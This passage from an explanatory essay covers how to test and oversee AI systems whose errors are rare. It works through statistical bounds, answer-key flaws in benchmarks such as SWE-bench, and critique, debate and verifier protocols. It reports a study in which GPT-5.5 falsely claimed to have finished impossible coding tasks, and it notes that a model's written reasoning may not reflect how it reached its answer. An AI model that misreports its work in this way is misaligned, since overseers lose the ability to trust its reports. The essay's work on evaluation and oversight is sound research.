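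This would partly help the bank. Running the system twice on the same agreement exposes many random errors, because the two answers differ, but it doesn't reveal a clause that the system misreads every time. A second run helps less when an agent acts as it goes, because it cannot take back a refund that the first run paid.

### More answers, and harder ones

The number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls, if the system is used more. If the bank's next system halves the error rate to 0.5%, and the bank in response has it read 600,000 figures a year instead of 200,000, errors will rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a year. If the bank still catches 60% of them, undetected errors will rise from 800 to 1,200.

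The catch rate may not stay the same either. If the bank keeps the same reviewers and they can check only a third of the figures, they will catch about 20% of the errors, and 2,400 will get through. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) analyses this shortage of reviewing time in institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Reviewers have to skip or skim items once the work needs more hours than they have. If the hours needed grow by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the overload by only 2.6 years.

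Naito's model is theoretical, but the growth assumed in it has already appeared in some areas. A study of more than two million preprints, cited by Naito, found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A bank is in a better position because it controls how many documents it gives the system. If somebody tracks the number of errors as well as the error rate, the bank can cap the volume or hire reviewers before it expands.

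People also give better systems harder work. Suppose that, along with the improvement to 0.5%, the bank keeps the original 200,000 figures and adds a new task. The system must now decide in 20,000 cases whether a borrower has broken the terms of a loan, and it gets 10% of those decisions wrong. It will make 1,000 errors on the figures and 2,000 on the decisions. The new system is better at the old job, yet total errors have risen by half and the overall error rate has gone up from 1% to about 1.4%. The new errors are probably more serious as well. (These numbers are invented, like all the bank's figures.)

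Current models still fail often on work of this kind. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best agent on its leaderboard, using Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, and neither is yet in the Princeton study. The leading agent's average score, 77.4%, is much higher than its pass rate, which suggests that many of its failed attempts are largely correct. Such work can be harder to review than an obvious failure.

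### Where newer models have cut errors sharply

Some errors do become less common as models improve. Across the Princeton leaderboard, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks and the most accurate in only 1%. This change is much larger than the overall reliability scores suggest, and it may matter more than consistency to a firm whose main worry is an agent that exceeds its authority.

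AI systems have also improved at longer tasks. Albayaydh and colleagues cite METR's finding from early 2025 that leading models succeeded on less than 10% of tasks that took people more than about four hours. By the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that took people nearly five hours. On WebArena, a test of using websites, the best reported success rate rose from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly 18 months, while people succeeded on about 78% of tasks.

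Some of the largest gains came from the system built around the model. In TravelPlanner, an agent has to plan a trip that satisfies many conditions, such as budget and dates. GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan 0.6% of the time. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and adding separate programs to check the plans raised it to about 65%. The conditions were precise enough for a program to test. This is also true of some of the load assistant's calculations, but of fewer of the hospital's questions.

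Albayaydh and colleagues find the most credible progress in short, well-defined tasks, such as choosing the right tool for a single request, and in narrow coding work. Reading one figure from a loan document is also short and well defined, so the bank has some reason to expect a newer model to make fewer errors. But to get from one wrong debt limit in 500 to one in 60,000, the system would have to halve its error rate almost seven times. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. If that holds for debt limits, the bank would be unwise to rely on a model upgrade alone to close the gap.

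## Testing for rare errors

Suppose a supplier offers the bank a new system and claims an error rate below 0.125%, the most the bank can allow. The bank checks 300 figures and finds no mistakes. This is only weak evidence for the claim, because a system with a 1% error rate would also get through 300 figures without a mistake about one time in twenty. The bank can calculate how many more figures it has to check for a clean result to be strong evidence, and the number is large.

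### The rule of three

If a system gets each answer wrong with probability $p$, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that $n$ answers are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually rule out any error rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This result is called the rule of three. After $n$ independent tests with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any $n$ above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of 3%.

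The 95% means that a system whose true error rate is exactly at the bound would fail the test 95% of the time. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the bank knew about it beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean results needed | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 |
| 1 in 800 (0.125%) | 2,400 | 600 |
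| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |
| 1 in 60,000 | 180,000 | 45,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 750,000 |

The bank can manage to check 2,400 figures. If a clerk needs only five minutes to find each one in its agreement, the test takes 200 hours. For debt limits, however, the bank allows at most one error in 60,000, and testing for that rate requires 180,000 results without an error. The bank reads only 10,000 debt limits a year, so the test would need 18 years' worth.

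Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hospital will accept one dangerous dose answer in 10,000, and that a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to work out the correct answer to each test question. The hospital then needs 30,000 test results with no dangerous answers. Working out the correct answers would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one pharmacist's working time.

### What one failure costs

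If the system fails once in $n$ tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and with two failures it rises to $6.3/n$. So if the hospital finds one dangerous answer among its 30,000, it can claim only that the rate is below about one in 6,300. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, it would need roughly 17,000 further cases without another failure, which would take more than 4,000 hours.

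Before it starts testing, the hospital should also fix the number of cases and the number of failures it will allow, rather than decide on those extra cases after seeing the failure. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test. If the hospital adds the extra cases for every system with one failure, that chance rises to nearly 8%.

A test that allows no failures also often rejects good systems. If the true rate is one dangerous answer in 20,000, twice as good as required, the chance of seeing no dangerous answers in 30,000 cases is $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. Even a system ten times as good as required passes only 74% of the time. A hospital that rejects a system on this test has therefore not shown that the system is unsafe. A larger test that allows some failures better separates good systems from bad ones, but is expensive. With about 194,000 cases and up to 12 failures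 allowed, the system that is twice as good as required would pass about 82% of the time, and one at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time.

### Why testing alone runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that no realistic amount of testing is enough to show that a system meets the strictest limits on failure. Their main example was aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

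They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. For an observer who starts with no useful information, they showed that after $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, this probability is one half. So an observer must see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure to have even odds that the next billion will also be free of failures. Nearly the same reasoning applies to answers. If the hospital has checked 30,000 answers, found none dangerous, and has no other evidence, there is only an even chance that the next 30,000 will also contain no dangerous answer.

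Even when engineers start with a strong belief that a program is reliable, a short test may add little to it. In another of their examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. A test without failures would support that conclusion only if they had already believed the odds were close to even (46% in one version of the calculation).

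Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. They considered a development team's track record, but even if all ten of its earlier products met their targets, an observer with no other information should still expect a one in 12 chance that the next one will miss its target. Finding and fixing faults can also help, but it has diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In data from one command and control system, making the average time between failures 3.6 times longer took almost 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification itself may be wrong about the real world.

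Littlewood and Strigini do not deny that extremely reliable software exists. They mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people learned this by using the switches, and a large outage followed in January 1990. They think better statistics cannot solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. One option they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which is also the hospital's limit.

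With a language model, the bottleneck is establishing the correct answers. A tester can run a million questions through it in a few days, but the hospital still needs a pharmacist to establish the correct answer to each one. The engineering firm can score a million cases without an expert where an ordinary program can recalculate the load, but the cases still have to resemble the beams its engineers actually design.

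### What prior evidence adds

The main reply to this argument is conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian calculations normally require a complete starting belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify such a belief, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when a test produces few or no failures. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for a goal the engineers aimed for and the assessor's confidence before testing that they met it. They then use whichever starting belief fits those statements and gives the most pessimistic result.

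Suppose the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the error rate is no higher than a goal $g$, and wants to show that it is no higher than some looser limit $b$. The most pessimistic belief puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at $g$ and everything else just above $b$. After $n$ clean results, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

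Suppose the hospital's goal is one dangerous answer in 100,000 and its limit is one in 10,000. If its assessor is 90% confident before testing that the system meets the goal, they need about 8,300 results without a dangerous answer, instead of 30,000, to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs about 32,700, and one who starts at 10% needs about 57,100.

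Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Standard statistics, as used in a RAND Corporation study, require 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Zhao and colleagues' method requires 69 million miles if one is 90% confident before testing that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if one is 10% confident.

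The saving holds only if the 90% is justified. That figure should come from experience, such as the share of similar systems with similar checks that proved as good as their makers hoped. The hospital has no such record for language models. For cars, Zhao and colleagues base their confidence mainly on simple safety mechanisms outside the machine-learning parts, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The hospital's nearest equivalent might be an ordinary program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

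Prior confidence can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however many clean results follow. It also greatly increases the extra testing needed after a failure. By the formula above, with 90% prior confidence, showing a rate of about four deaths per billion miles would take about 190 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues put the requirement at 3.9 billion miles if one death occurs.

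Updates cause a similar problem, and AI suppliers update often. Suppose the old version of the car has completed its 69 million miles. The new version needs no further testing if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99% certainty it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million, far more than the old version needed from scratch. It can need more because the 90% confidence in the goal applied only to the old version, and believing that the new one is probably no worse is a much weaker starting point.

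Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most pessimistic starting belief depends on the claim being assessed. The worst belief for "the error rate is below 0.125%" differs from the worst one for "the next thousand answers will be right". Zhao and colleagues show that using the worst case for one kind of claim to assess another can make the result too optimistic.

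Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the starting belief should honestly reflect all the available information rather than lean toward caution, because cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when they are used in later calculations. If the bank calculated its expected losses as though its 0.125% upper bound were the actual error rate, it might overestimate them and keep a worse manual process. This is a sound objection to using bounds in cost estimates, but it is weaker when the bank only has to decide whether to accept a system that could miss a debt limit, because too much optimism then does far more harm than too much caution.

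### Why checking calibration can cost more

None of these tests uses the confidence a system states in its answers. If the bank wanted to use it, for example by sending reviewers only the figures with less than 99% confidence, it would have to check that this confidence is well calibrated. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that this check becomes harder as errors become rarer.

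To measure calibration, a tester sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. The number of bands is a compromise. Wide bands can hide real gaps that cancel out, while narrow bands hold so few answers that chance alone produces gaps. With $B$ bands and $m$ answers of known correctness, Wang puts the hidden part at no more than $L/B$ and the chance part at about $\sqrt{eB/m}$. Here $e$ is the error rate, and $L$ limits how quickly the gap can change as stated confidence changes. Choosing the best $B$ means that measuring calibration to within $\delta$ takes roughly

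$$m \approx \frac{Le}{\delta^3}$$

checked answers, leaving out a constant.

If $\delta$ stays fixed, a more accurate system needs fewer checked answers. With $L = 1$, measuring calibration to within half a percentage point takes about 80,000 checked answers at an error rate of 1%, but only 10,000 at 0.125%. The number rises only if $\delta$ has to shrink as errors become rarer. There is a good case for shrinking it, because half a percentage point is four times an error rate of 0.125%. If the bank wants $\delta$ to be half the error rate, the formula becomes $8L/e^2$, and the number of checked answers needed rises from 80,000 at 1% to about 5.1 million at 0.125%.

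Bounding the error rate takes far fewer test results than checking calibration, because the bank only has to count mistakes and can ignore the AI's stated confidence. Under the rule of three, the bank needs 300 results without an error to bound the rate at 1%, and 2,400 to bound it at 0.125%. Lowering the bound eightfold takes eight times as many results, compared with 64 times as many for calibration at matching precision. Wang's example from MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, shows a similar gap. At an error rate of 16%, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration.

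Wang calls the result a law, which is too strong for now. The result assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with stated confidence, so it does not cover a system whose accuracy suddenly drops above some confidence level. The paper also gives two growth rates, $1/e^2$ in the introduction and $1/e$ in a later theorem. The lower rate fits the easier task of detecting a gap at a single known confidence level. The supporting data also contain at least one odd result, a 100% error rate for one model on 701 two-choice questions from WinoGrande. Guessing would get about half right, so the fault is probably in the scoring.

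Still, the paper suggests that testers can check fewer answers if they pick cases according to their stated confidence instead of taking them as they come. The number needed then falls to about $e/\delta^2$, again leaving out a constant. For the bank at 0.125%, that is around 3,200.

### Choosing the test cases

All these numbers depend on the test cases resembling real use, being independent, and being scored correctly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes its estimates conditional on a stated scoring process, so errors in the answer key would make the estimates wrong too.

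The bank should draw its figures at random from its own recent loan documents. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert test results between settings. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) treats the training data as part of an AI system's environment, so a kind of agreement missing from that data falls outside the conditions the developers prepared for. If the supplier chooses the test cases, it may choose tidy documents. The bank can check for this by comparing the mix of documents in the test with the mix in its files. If scanned agreements make up 5% of the test and 30% of the files, the test result will probably be too good. If the bank doesn't check, the problem will show up in early use as an error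 rate above the supposed upper bound.

A purely random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. Among 2,400 random figures, only about 120 would be debt limits, and even if all 120 were correct, the bank could not rule out error rates below 2.5% for that group. The bank could instead test 1,200 debt limits and 1,200 other figures, then weight each group by its share of real work: 5% for debt limits and 95% for the rest. The bank's current system gets 0.2% of debt limits and slightly over 1% of other figures wrong, so its true overall error rate is 1%. Without the weights, the 2,400 results would give a rate of about 0.6%. If the overall rate changes with the mix of test cases while the rate within each group stays the same, the weights have probably been left out.

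Oversampling can also save the hospital work. Suppose only one question in ten, such as those about children or patients with kidney failure, could lead to a dangerous dose. A limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 questions overall is then a limit of one in 1,000 within that group. Testing for that limit takes 3,000 clean results, and 750 hours instead of 7,500. This works only if the other nine-tenths of questions are harmless. Even one dangerous answer among them shows that the hospital has defined the risky group too narrowly.

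Averaging error bounds from separately tested groups makes the overall bound too pessimistic. If the bank tests ten equally common document types and finds no errors in 300 results for each, it can put an upper bound of 1% on each type's error rate. Averaging those bounds gives 1% overall, although 3,000 error-free results from a random sample would support a bound of 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. The bank should use the separate bounds for each group and calculate the overall bound from all the results together.

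### Repeats, rewordings and clusters

For estimating the overall error rate, asking 300 questions a hundred times each is much less useful to the hospital than asking 30,000 different questions. If the system misunderstands a drug interaction that none of the 300 questions involves, repeating them won't reveal the problem. Repeats also add little if the system gets each question nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They are useful for finding questions that the system gets right most of the time but not always, and they take little extra work because the pharmacist only has to work out each correct answer once.

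If one pharmacist writes every question in full sentences, the test will also miss errors that appear when a nurse types abbreviations. To look for them, the hospital can word each question in several ways and count the questions that get a wrong answer in at least one wording. A pharmacist should read the reworded questions too, because a small change can alter the correct dose, and a right answer would then be marked wrong.

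Cases can also be related in less obvious ways. The bank's 2,400 figures might come from 120 agreements, with 20 figures from each. Figures in the same agreement share its layout, scan quality and amendments, so the system tends to get them right or wrong together. If $r$ is the correlation between results from the same agreement, and each agreement supplies $k$ figures, a common approximation divides the sample size by $1+(k-1)r$. With $r = 0.3$, the 2,400 figures provide only about as much information as 360 independent ones, and a test that finds no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 0.8% instead of 0.125%.

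When a test finds errors, this kind of clustering is easy to see, because most of the errors come from a few agreements. A test that finds no errors gives the bank no warning of it. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that when test results aren't independent, software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. Assuming independence can therefore make an assessment extremely optimistic.

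In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the same two researchers find that a run of tests with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with some, presumably because scattered failures are evidence that test cases do not fail together. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence may as well not test, since further tests without failures eventually reduce confidence that the system is reliable enough.

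The bank can avoid much of the problem by taking one figure from each of 2,400 agreements, although agreements written from the same template will still be related. At the hospital, errors may instead cluster within a session. Salako and Zhao note that a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make later failures more likely. A wrong dose early in a session could similarly affect later answers. If nurses ask several questions in one session, the hospital should test whole sessions and count each as one case.

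### Questions the system has seen before

A system may do well on a test because its training data included the questions. A lower score on new questions of similar difficulty is a warning sign. Testers can check this more directly by changing a question's details. If they halve a patient's weight and the system still gives the original dose, it may be repeating a remembered answer.

The bank's loan files are private, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data before the first test. If a system fails and the supplier gets the list of errors and corrects them, the new version might score perfectly on the same 2,400 figures, even if it is no better at reading other agreements or the fix has introduced a new fault. The bank should keep enough unused figures for a second test and start its count again from zero.

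## Checking a system that knows more than its checker

Tests and reviews need a checker who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Once a system is more accurate than its checker, the checker is wrong in most of their disagreements.

Suppose the bank has a clerk read all 200,000 figures again without seeing the system's answers. The system gets 1% of them wrong and the clerk gets 5% wrong (both rates are invented). Assume that their errors are independent, and that their answers differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If $s$ is the system's error rate and $k$ is the clerk's, the chance that the system is wrong when they disagree is

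$$\frac{s(1-k)}{s(1-k)+k(1-s)} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0095+0.0495} \approx 16\%.$$

The system and the clerk disagree 11,800 times a year. The system is wrong in 1,900 of these cases and the clerk in 9,900. If the clerk always overrules the system, the final error rate is the clerk's 5%, or 10,000 wrong figures a year instead of the 2,000 the system would produce alone.

The disagreements are still useful, because 95% of the system's errors are among the 6% of figures on which the system and the clerk disagree. A third person could reread the agreement in each disputed case. But that person has to choose correctly more than 84% of the time, or the bank would do better to accept all the system's answers. The requirement rises as the system improves. If the system met the bank's 0.125% limit and the clerk's error rate stayed at 5%, the system would be wrong in only 2% of disagreements, and the third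 person would have to be right in almost 98% of them.

### What changes without the assumptions

The system and the clerk may both misread the same smudged scan. If the clerk repeats half of the system's errors, the two will agree on 1,000 wrong figures a year. A third reader who sees only their disagreements will miss all of these, even if that reader never makes a mistake. If the clerk's errors were independent of the system's, the two would agree on at most 100 wrong figures a year.

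*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such overlap. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies wherever reviewers' approval shapes the training. In a test the paper cites, GPT-5.5 was given impossible coding tasks and, in 29% of samples, falsely reported that it had finished.

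Agreement is also less informative if the clerk sees the system's answer first, because an inattentive clerk may accept it unchecked. The clerk's 5% error rate is also only an average. If the clerk gets 0.5% of handwritten amendments wrong and the system gets 10% wrong, the system is at fault in 96% of their disagreements about these amendments, so the clerk should overrule it in those cases.

The calculation also treats the two answers as the only evidence. If the clerk can point to an amendment that changed the interest rate, the error rates hardly matter, because anyone can read the amendment.

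### Errors in the answer key

An answer key is also a checker, and it can be less accurate than the system it scores. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers widely used to measure progress. It scores a solution by running tests on the code. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

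The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones o3 struggled with. But even if all the others were sound, 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, would be flawed. A system that solved every sound problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not specify. It had recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

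OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. After the pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

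The bank's answer key may be wrong too. In the clinical research described earlier, 0.14% of values were still wrong after two people had typed them independently. At that rate, a key for the bank's test of 2,400 figures would contain about three errors, and a flawless system would have less than a 4% chance of matching every figure. The bank should check the agreement wherever the system and the key differ. It should also recheck a random sample of the matches, because rechecking only the mismatches can lower the measured error rate but never raise it.

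At the hospital there may be no document that settles the matter. Pharmacists often estimate how fast a man's kidneys clear a drug with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

$$\text{clearance} = \frac{(140-\text{age}) \times \text{weight}}{72 \times \text{creatinine}}.$$

Pharmacists don't all agree on whether to use a heavy patient's actual weight or the ideal weight for his height when estimating kidney function. For a hypothetical 80-year-old man who weighs 90 kg, has an ideal weight of 66 kg and has a blood creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dL, the estimated creatinine clearance is about 62 millilitres a minute by actual weight and 46 by ideal weight. If the drug's instructions halve the dose below 50, two careful pharmacists who choose different weights will give doses that differ by a factor of two.

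If two pharmacists choose different doses for good reasons, an answer key that lists only one dose will mark the other wrong. The hospital could have two pharmacists answer every test question separately, and accept either dose when both have good reasons. If the pharmacists disagree on one question in 100, a test that allows only one answer per question can't show that the system makes fewer than one error in 10,000.

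### Answers that are cheaper to check than to produce

A weaker checker can still be useful if a mistake is easy to see once someone points it out. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "witness-admitting" if a checker can confirm that an answer is wrong by examining only a small part of it. The evidence of the mistake, or witness, might be a failing test case, a counterexample or an algebraic slip.

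Many of the bank's answers are quick to check. If the system quotes the clause that sets a debt limit of €5 million, a clerk can find the clause in seconds. If it lists a borrower's loans and their total, a spreadsheet can add them up and compare the total with the ledger. But when the system reports that an agreement has no debt limit, there is nothing to quote, and the clerk has to read the whole agreement. The bank might therefore give "not found" answers much more review time than quoted figures.

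Formal proofs are the clearest example of answers that people can verify without following the argument. The author writes the theorem and each step in a language that lets a program check whether the proof is valid. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim in the accompanying text. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, only some of them with formal proofs. Mathematicians have to read the others line by line, and this work is growing. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging some use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution.

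A prognosis is much harder to check. If the hospital's assistant gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, neither survival nor death shows that the figure was wrong. The hospital could compare such forecasts with what happened to hundreds of patients, but only after five years, by which time it will probably have replaced the model. Similarly, an engineer can recalculate how far a concrete beam should sag over 50 years, but cannot yet check the assumptions about how people will use the building.

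Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that citations let a reader verify what a source says, but not how the AI weighed it against other sources. They cite older studies in which GPT-4 invented 28.6% of the references in medical review tasks, and legal research tools produced false content for 17% to 34% of queries even though they retrieved documents. They propose that AI systems write out their reasoning patterns as structured records, which experts can inspect and endorse for later users. An engineer could then reject a bad rule of thumb. But a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, so endorsing the record may not make the next answer any safer.

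### Breaking an answer into separate checks

Replacing "is this right?" with several narrower questions can help a weaker checker. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI checker that does this for AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The checker writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the criteria against them. In a separate pass, it looks for anything the agent did that nobody asked for, such as adding an extra item to a shopping basket.

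Two earlier checkers wrongly accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed attempts. The new one accepted between 1% and 8%, which the abstract describes as "near zero". If a checker missed 8% of the 2,000 errors the bank's system makes each year, 160 would go undetected, more than the 100 the bank can tolerate. If it missed 1%, only 20 would.

Some of the improvement may come from using a newer model, since the new checker runs on GPT-5.2 and the older ones run on o4-mini and GPT-4o. The results also depend on human labels. In another collection of web tasks that Rosset and colleagues cite, expert annotators agreed with each other only 89.3% of the time.

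The criteria can be wrong. Early versions of the checker added requirements that were not in the task, as did many of the SWE-bench tests. Even good criteria can miss an error in how the parts fit together. A summary might quote ten loan figures correctly but leave out a subsidiary's debt, and so wrongly state that the borrower is within its limits. Bowkis and colleagues describe a related problem in which several pieces of evidence look independent but share an assumption, as when three checks all use the same outdated agreement and are therefore no better than one.

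### Critiques and debate

Another approach is to have a second AI system look for errors and show them to the checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of AI models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it critiqued the answer and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers after reading only the proposer's defence.

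The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge gains little by accepting everything. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, gained 14 points when judging the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

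The other two pairs showed no significant gain. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answer much less often once they had a critique, and treated the critic's objection as evidence instead of a claim to verify. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, and both kinds of task tested can be verified by programs. But the bank could run the same test before buying an AI critic, by planting known errors in a sample of loan files and measuring whether the critic finds more of them than reviewers do and whether reviewers open the document when the critic objects. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the bank may not need to pay for further rounds of argument.

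In a full debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 non-experts on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The share of participants who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change consistent with chance.

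The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

An accuracy of 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and the bank's system is already right 99% of the time. If the bank had a second AI always argue against the first over every figure, and its staff chose correctly 57.6% of the time, the error rate would rise from 1% to about 42%. Elasky and colleagues' critic avoids some of this problem because it can agree. Debate seems better suited to answers that are already in dispute.

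*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge who hears one adviser. In the earlier experiments it reviews, judges did worse with one adviser than with a debate when the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a bank whose system is wrong 1% of the time should not expect the same result. Many human errors in those experiments arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which is a good reason to show reviewers the clause itself before the system's argument about it.

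### Comparing systems without an answer key

Critiques can also replace the answer key in a benchmark. Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 mathematics questions and answer one another's, which gave 2,464 answers. They kept a question only if the answer from the model that wrote it survived criticism from all the other models. Another model's answer then counted as correct unless the model that wrote the question could show a specific error in it. Other models voted on each alleged error, and people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science settled the cases where the vote was not unanimous. This took about 90 hours of human work.

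The resulting rankings agreed fairly well with those from three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). They hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest model at answering, replaced people as the judge of the alleged errors.

The method is better at comparing two systems than at establishing an error rate, because a wrong answer can survive if every critic misses the mistake. Of the pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Between leading models, at most 0.4% of pairs did. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors escape as models improve. It could also mean that leading models make the same mistakes, since two answers that are wrong in the same way don't contradict each other.

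### What the checker cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an evaluation can certify no more than its evaluator can distinguish. Let $P(s)$ be everything the evaluator perceives about a case $s$. If $P(s) = P(s')$, the evaluator must give both cases the same verdict, because a verdict depends only on what the evaluator perceives. If the correct answers differ, the evaluator will misjudge at least one reply.

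Mahran's example is a judge who marks worked solutions by reading only the final digit. There are 20 kinds of solution, since each of the ten digits can come with valid or flawed reasoning, but the judge can distinguish only ten. A system that misreads an 8 as a 3 will fail if the judge tries both digits, but a system that follows the reasoning and one that ignores it can get identical marks. Passing therefore shows only that the system makes the distinctions the judge makes. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning would let the pair distinguish all 20 kinds, but adding one who also reads only the digit would not help.

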